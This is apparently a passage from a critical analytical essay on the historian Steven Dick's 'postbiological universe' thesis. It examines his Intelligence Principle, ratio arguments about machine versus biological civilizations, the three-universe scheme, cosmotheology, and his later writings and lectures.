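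Denning finds little agreement among social scientists on how societies evolve, and most reject the idea of a single path. She does discuss one study that might encourage Dick. Peter Peregrine and colleagues studied 20 societies known from archaeology and found that their traits could be ranked, from trade between societies at the lowest rank to writing at the highest. A society with any one trait usually had all the lower-ranked ones. When the team checked the dates in eight regions of the world, the traits had generally appeared in that order. Critics replied that such a ranking does not explain why one trait follows another, and an earlier test on a modern society had shown that this kind of ranking can give the wrong sequence. The ranking also ends with writing, which appeared thousands of years before computers.

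Denning's survey raises two more problems for the principle. A trait can become widespread because people copy one another, without giving anyone an advantage, so the spread of knowledge-seeking would not prove that it drives culture. Beliefs can also override material pressures, as egalitarian beliefs sometimes do. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) similarly objects that Dick presumes culture must lead to non-biological intelligence. Its discussion begins with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that nobody has yet proved that intelligence has any survival value.

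The political philosopher Francis Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick grants that moral resistance to replacing our species could be much stronger than enthusiasts expect, but answers that it may fade in the long run "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". But Fukuyama's proposal is a reason to doubt the principle, so Dick can't use the principle to dismiss the proposal.

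A better answer would rely on the long timescales involved. Suppose that a ban on machine successors has one chance in 10,000 of failing each year. The chance that it lasts 100,000 years is (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Replacement would then be nearly inevitable, even without a central drive towards intelligence. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but a society that had kept its ban for millennia might have become very good at enforcing it.

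Dick's argument also requires that machines be capable of replacing us. He adopts what he calls the strong AI position, that people can build machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence, and he cites the philosopher John Searle as an opponent. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man's answers could be perfect even though he understood none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Dick replies that strong AI will prove "increasingly true" as the field has more time to develop, but more time doesn't answer Searle's objection, which is about principle rather than engineering. Most of Dick's argument holds even if Searle is right, because a machine could do everything an intelligent being does, and displace its makers, without understanding anything.

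Progress in AI supports Dick's claim that machines can match human intelligence. The physicist Frank Tipler predicted in 1994 that people would be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human in "about thirty-odd years", and AI systems of 2026 write working software and prove new theorems. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) suggests that we may already have created "an effectively alien intelligence" on Earth, and that the same may have happened elsewhere. This progress does not show whether societies will let machines replace them, or whether a civilization of machines could sustain itself for a billion years.

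### One civilization in a million

Dick ends his case by concluding that only one civilization in a million is biological. He gets this ratio by comparing a thousand years with a billion, because biological civilizations with technology last "a few thousand years" and intelligence has had billions of years to develop.

The comparison works only if nearly every civilization makes the transition and then survives. Suppose that one new civilization arises every 1,000 years and stays biological for 1,000 years, so there is always one biological civilization. Suppose also that a share s of them then last a billion years as machines, while the rest die out. A million civilizations arise in a billion years, so after that time there are s × 1,000,000 machine civilizations.

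| Share s that lasts a billion years as machines | Biological civilizations | Machine civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 |

The top row of the table gives Dick's figure. His wider conclusion, that most civilizations are machines, holds for any share above one in a million. He says that lifetimes must "typically" exceed 1,000 years, but the table shows that a weaker condition is enough. Even if almost all civilizations destroyed themselves, the few survivors would still make up the majority.

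Civilizations that refuse to build machine successors would weaken Dick's estimate much more than extinction would. If one civilization in 100 refused and lasted a billion years in biological form, while the other 99 became machines, there would be about 10,000 biological civilizations and 990,000 machine ones. Machines would still be the majority, but the biological share would be 10,000 times Dick's figure. The outcome depends mainly on whether long-lived civilizations choose to become machines, the question for which he has the least evidence.

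Dick says that he makes "no more, and no fewer, assumptions" than standard SETI about how likely or abundant intelligence is. This is correct for the ratio of machine to biological civilizations, because if civilizations arose ten times less often, both kinds would be ten times rarer. His argument could also work with fewer civilizations than SETI needs. If one arose every ten million years and 1 in 100 lasted a billion years as machines, the galaxy would contain one machine civilization on average, but a biological one only 0.01 per cent of the time. If intelligence has arisen only here, though, there are no machine civilizations to find, and the universe could become postbiological only in the future. Dick also assumes several things that SETI does not, most importantly the Intelligence Principle and the long survival of machines.

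### What machine civilizations would want

Writers who adopted the Intelligence Principle used it to predict how machines would behave. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), assumed that advanced civilizations try to compute as efficiently as possible, which they called the most controversial of their eight assumptions. Physics limits the number of bits a computer can process with energy E at temperature T to E / (kT ln 2), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so halving the temperature doubles the limit. Because starlight keeps the inner galaxy warmer than the edge, they concluded that machine civilizations would migrate outwards and that ordinary radio searches near the Sun would find nothing. Those searches would also find nothing in an empty galaxy, so the paper's more useful prediction is that astronomers should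 find signs of large-scale engineering around the rims of other spiral galaxies.

Twenty years later, *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which Dick co-authored, considered artificial minds in nearly the opposite place, drawing power from the enormous black holes at the centres of galaxies. It cites an argument that compact, hot machines do more computing per unit of mass, even though cold ones waste less energy. The Intelligence Principle does not determine whether a civilization would prefer speed or efficiency, so it is compatible with machines near the galaxy's centre or in its outer regions. Signals could take days or years to cross a structure around such a black hole, so it might hold a loose federation of minds rather than a single one. The report also notes that researchers still disagree about the definition of "post-biological".

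Dick justified the Intelligence Principle by the advantage that knowledge gives to competing people and societies. Applying it to machines raises a deeper difficulty, because if they no longer compete in that way, he needs another reason to expect them to go on seeking knowledge. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that a postbiological civilization would lose most biological motives, including the urge to expand into every available space, which would help explain why nobody has colonized the Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) doubts that such civilizations would stay in their home systems, since they could do most of their computing locally and still send cheap, quiet probes to nearby stars as insurance.

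Dick concludes that SETI astronomers should not confine their searches to planets around Sun-like stars. Postbiologicals might roam between the stars, talk mainly to one another, and prefer receiving our signals to sending their own. Tough proposed looking for their probes in our solar system and inviting them to reply over the internet. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) recommends searching for anomalies, meaning large, lasting physical effects that natural processes do not explain. Astronomers could look for these without first deciding what the machines want.

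## Three possible universes in Dick's later essays and Space, Time, and Aliens

When Dick addressed the American Astronomical Society in January 2003, he still offered a choice between a physical and a biological universe. He mentioned the third possibility only in the last sentence of his abstract, writing that, on a long view, "it is possible we may live in a postbiological universe". The journal paper arguing for that possibility came out five months later.

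By 2005 Dick had given the postbiological universe equal rank with the other two. That January, as retiring president of the Philosophical Society of Washington, he presented all three in a lecture called "Three Views of the Universe", where he called the postbiological worldview "rarely broached". The three became a fixed scheme in his 2009 chapter on cosmic evolution. He repeated it in a 2012 journal paper, which grew out of a lecture in Brazil based on the 2009 volume, and used it again that year to frame a survey of open problems in astrobiology. The later papers spread the scheme more widely but added little evidence for it.

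The scheme combines two questions: whether cosmic evolution commonly produces intelligence and, if it does, whether culture commonly replaces that intelligence with machines. Finding microbes on Mars would bear on the first question but hardly on the second.

The labels can also overlap. Dick defines the physical universe by how rarely life arises, and the postbiological one by what most intelligence is made of. If intelligence evolved only once in our galaxy, billions of years ago, and its machines then spread everywhere, as Allen Tough thought possible, the galaxy would be physical by the first definition and postbiological by the second.

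### The human future in each universe

Dick attaches a different "human destiny" to each universe. He uses the term modestly, for the range of futures that nature leaves open to us. He knew that historians dislike the word "destiny" because it reminds them of Manifest Destiny, the doctrine that American colonists had a right to expand westward. Theologians had used it too, including Reinhold Niebuhr, who placed human destiny outside nature altogether in lectures he began in 1939.

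In a physical universe, humans are alone or nearly so, and the future of life depends on how well they look after the Earth. In about two billion years the Sun will be bright enough to set off a runaway greenhouse effect on Earth, but Dick expects our descendants to have left for another star long before then. They would have to keep moving as stars died, until galaxies stopped forming new stars in about 100 trillion years. He thinks humans would eventually populate the universe.

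In a biological universe, Dick says, humans would "almost certainly" interact with extraterrestrials and might join a "galactic club" of civilizations that share knowledge. He worries about how we would behave, since humans have fought over superficial differences of race and nation. He later said, in a 2014 interview excerpted in Gizmodo's *Could Biological Life Be Just A Passing Phase In The Universe?*, that people are "much too sanguine" about our ability to communicate with other intelligent life.

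In a postbiological universe, most of those neighbours are machines, and they may show us what we will become. Dick suggests this as another reason to search for them. Conversely, if astronomers found a biological civilization that had kept its technology for a million years, they would have good evidence that the change to machines is avoidable.

The first and third futures are less distinct than Dick's scheme implies. His 2003 argument applies to any technological civilization that lasts more than about a thousand years, including ours. If it is right, the travellers who leave the dying Earth will be machines, and an empty universe will become postbiological once they have spread through it. Dick came close to saying this in 2003, when he wrote that his earlier idea of an "interstellar humanity" remained valid if "humanity" included our artificial progeny. On that reading, the three universes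 differ mainly in whom we would meet.

The scheme also has no separate future for the "weak" biological universe, in which microbes are common and intelligence is rare. Humans there would be free to spread, as in a physical universe, but would often reach planets that already had life. Dick discusses a principle that applies here, the "cosmocentric ethic" proposed by Mark Lupisella and John Logsdon, which places the universe rather than humanity at the centre of a system of values. It would require settlers to consider the interests of alien organisms, even primitive ones, before remaking a planet to suit themselves.

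### How machine intelligences might behave

Dick says with some confidence that machine intelligences could repair and improve themselves, and would tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. A machine could also pass all its knowledge to its successor, whereas a human child has to learn everything afresh. Dick calls this "effective immortality", because the most important part of the machine would survive.

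He is much less sure what they would do with these abilities. Immortal machines would be capable of "great good or evil" over a far larger region than any biological species could affect. The Intelligence Principle implies that machines would go on seeking knowledge. How they used it would be a question of values, "no less than for humans". In 2009 he said that question could not yet be answered.

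Dick illustrates the range with science fiction. Some of Isaac Asimov's robots travel the galaxy trying to influence events for the better, under laws that forbid them to harm people. Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers are near-sentient machines whose makers programmed them to find and destroy life. Dick allows that real machines could acquire harmful purposes from their makers' programming or through their own later evolution. He also cites the physicist and novelist David Brin, who pointed out that deadly probes of this kind would explain why SETI astronomers have heard nothing.

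Dick hopes postbiologicals will be curious about young civilizations. He expects them to study these civilizations as anthropologists study human origins, and thinks they would probably take an interest in culture, since culture produced them. But a curious machine might not treat a young civilization well. If it wanted knowledge above everything else, it might watch the civilization for centuries or dismantle its planet to build a larger computer, and either would be compatible with the Intelligence Principle.

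### The room left for choice

In the 2009 chapter, Dick concedes that his three universes "may be facts that the universe imposes on us", but says that humans would still have great scope for choice within them. He supports this with a passage from George Gaylord Simpson, the biologist who had mocked exobiology. Simpson thought that humans were the first species able to influence their own evolution, and wrote that "it would be rash, indeed, to attempt to predict" what they would choose.

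Dick's appeal to Simpson is awkward because in 2003 Dick predicted the choice, writing that any society able to increase its intelligence would do so "or fail to do so at its own peril". If that prediction is sound, humans can choose only how and when to change. But if Simpson was right, Dick has no firm basis for saying what thousands of alien societies chose.

The postbiological universe also differs from the other two because it would result at least partly from decisions. Some society has to build the first thinking machines, whereas nobody decides how often life begins. A young species like ours would have had no part in those decisions and would find a galaxy full of such machines already there. Dick acknowledges that the transition raises moral dilemmas and reopens the old problem of destiny and free will, but he does not resolve the conflict with his own principle.

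### Cosmotheology

Superior machines also have a place in what Dick calls cosmotheology, a theology that starts from the universe as astronomers now describe it. Two of its five principles bear on the postbiological universe. One is that humanity probably stands "near the bottom, or at best midway" among intelligent beings. The other is that people should be open to the idea of a natural God, a superior intelligence within the universe that has no supernatural powers.

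Dick infers our low rank in intelligence from the age of the universe and the youth of our species. If, for example, the ages of other civilizations were spread evenly from zero to five billion years, only one in a million would be younger than 5,000 years, roughly the age of ours. But we would rank low only if other civilizations exist and intelligence keeps rising with age. Whether they exist is the open question of the biological universe, and the assumption that intelligence keeps rising comes close to the Intelligence Principle. In a physical universe, humans could be the most intelligent beings there are.

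Dick had linked machines to gods in the 2003 paper, suggesting that cultural evolution might continue beyond artificial intelligence and end in beings with something like omniscience and omnipotence. In 2009 he added that a natural God need not intervene in human history or give anyone cause for religious war. He accepted that many believers would not regard this as theology, and that some might prefer the name "cosmophilosophy".

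Their objection has some force. A being that evolved within the universe did not create it, so its existence could not explain why there is a universe. Its power would not make it good either, since Dick leaves open how such beings would behave. It could have a god's knowledge and power, but many worshippers want more than that from a god.

Dick expects the adjustment to be hardest for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which hold that God made humans in his image. Darwin argued that humans descended from animals, but they could still see themselves as the top of life on Earth. In a postbiological universe, other minds would probably rank above them. Dick himself grew up in a Catholic family and served as an altar boy, and one of his sisters is a Benedictine nun. He told Phillips in 2020 that he is not religious, unless cosmotheology counts as a religion.

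### Space, Time, and Aliens (2020)

Dick gathered four decades of papers in *Space, Time, and Aliens*, which Springer published in May 2020. The book has 799 pages and 42 chapters, and its common theme is the connection between cosmos and culture. Much of it is about subjects other than extraterrestrials, including the Naval Observatory, the moons of Mars, the transits of Venus and the classification of Pluto.

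The contents of *Space, Time, and Aliens* fall into seven parts, and the papers that matter for the postbiological universe are in three places:

| Part | Chapter | Subject | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. The Biological Universe | 3 | from the physical world to the biological universe | 1991 |
| I | 4 | the biophysical cosmology | 1997 |
| I | 5 | the biological universe revisited | 2005 |
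| II. Cosmic Evolution and Implications of Alien Life | 8 | cosmic evolution and human destiny | 2009 |
| II | 12 | the postbiological universe | 2003 |
| VII. Envoi | 41 | interstellar humanity | 2000 |

Part I follows the order in which Dick developed the idea of a biological universe. After that the order reverses. The 2009 scheme of three universes comes first, then the 2003 argument for the third, the postbiological universe, and near the end the 2000 essay, which treats robots as a detail of human expansion into space. Dick put cosmotheology in chapter 13, directly after the postbiological paper, so the discussion of superior minds leads into one about gods.

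The collection gives the postbiological universe a fairly small place. Dick named Part I after the biological universe but named no part after the postbiological one. He also left out several pieces he had written to promote the idea. His website lists 2008 articles for *New Scientist* and *Popular Science*, the second titled "Could Robot Aliens Exist?", and a 2009 paper on the postbiological universe and our future in space. He may have left these out to avoid repetition, since Chapter 12 makes the full case.

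Dick wrote new introductions for the first six parts. Reviewing the book in the *Journal of Astronomical History and Heritage*, the historian of astronomy David DeVorkin praised its "perceptive contemporary commentary" on how Dick's questions had fared over the years, naming the search for life, how common life is, the history of astronomy, and the classification of astronomical objects. Richard McKim, in *The Observatory*, called Dick's writing thoughtful and well researched, and found "much of" the book an interesting read and a useful work of reference. In these remarks, which the publisher selected, neither reviewer judges whether machines have replaced biological minds.

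### Dick's confidence since 2003

Dick made his boldest claims in the 2003 paper, where he wrote that civilizations more than a thousand years into their computer age would "almost certainly" be postbiological and put biological civilizations at one in a million. In the 2009 chapter he said only that a postbiological universe was possible if civilizations last a few hundred or a few thousand years. He gave no ratio and concluded that we do not yet know which of the three universes is real. But he and Lupisella reprinted the 2003 paper in the same volume, and he reprinted it again in 2020, so he had not withdrawn the stronger claims.

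The two positions can be consistent, because "almost certainly" applied only to civilizations that exist and last. Suppose there is an even chance that long-lived civilizations are common, and a 95 per cent chance that such civilizations become machines. The chance of a postbiological universe is then 0.5 × 0.95, or slightly under half. The figures are invented, but they show how Dick could be confident that long-lived civilizations become machines and still be unsure that the universe is postbiological.

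Universe Today was less careful with the distinction in a popular account of Dick's later paper on the subject, where it wrote that most worlds "out there are already postbiological". In the abstract of a lecture with the same title as that paper, Dick had said only that extraterrestrials "may have long ago advanced" to artificial intelligence, and had asked SETI scientists, social scientists and AI experts to consider the idea's strengths and weaknesses.

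Dick was still tentative in the 2014 interview, which he gave at the end of his year as the Library of Congress's astrobiology chair. If the universe is biological and cultures evolve, he said, then "maybe biological life is just a passing phase". He also treated the discovery of life as only a matter of time. Four years later, in *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact*, he argued that this discovery is likely and that evolution probably operates everywhere, in culture as well as biology. The second claim would support the postbiological thesis, but the book is about how people would react to finding life. In its introduction, Dick mentions postbiologicals among the exotic ideas he has taken up with the help of science fiction, and separately mentions "runaway" artificial intelligence as a problem that researchers on Earth have begun to study.

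The machines had a more prominent place in a lecture Dick gave in Kansas City in November 2024. In its announcement, the Linda Hall Library (2024) listed "biological or postbiological (AI!)" among the possible discoveries and said he would explain how human destiny differs between a universe full of life, a postbiological universe and one where we are alone. AI had advanced a long way since 2003, but the postbiological universe was still one of three possibilities. Dick has kept working on the idea, and in 2026 he co-authored the workshop report on artificial minds around black holes. Since 2003 he has become more confident that we will find life, but no more confident that most intelligence is artificial.
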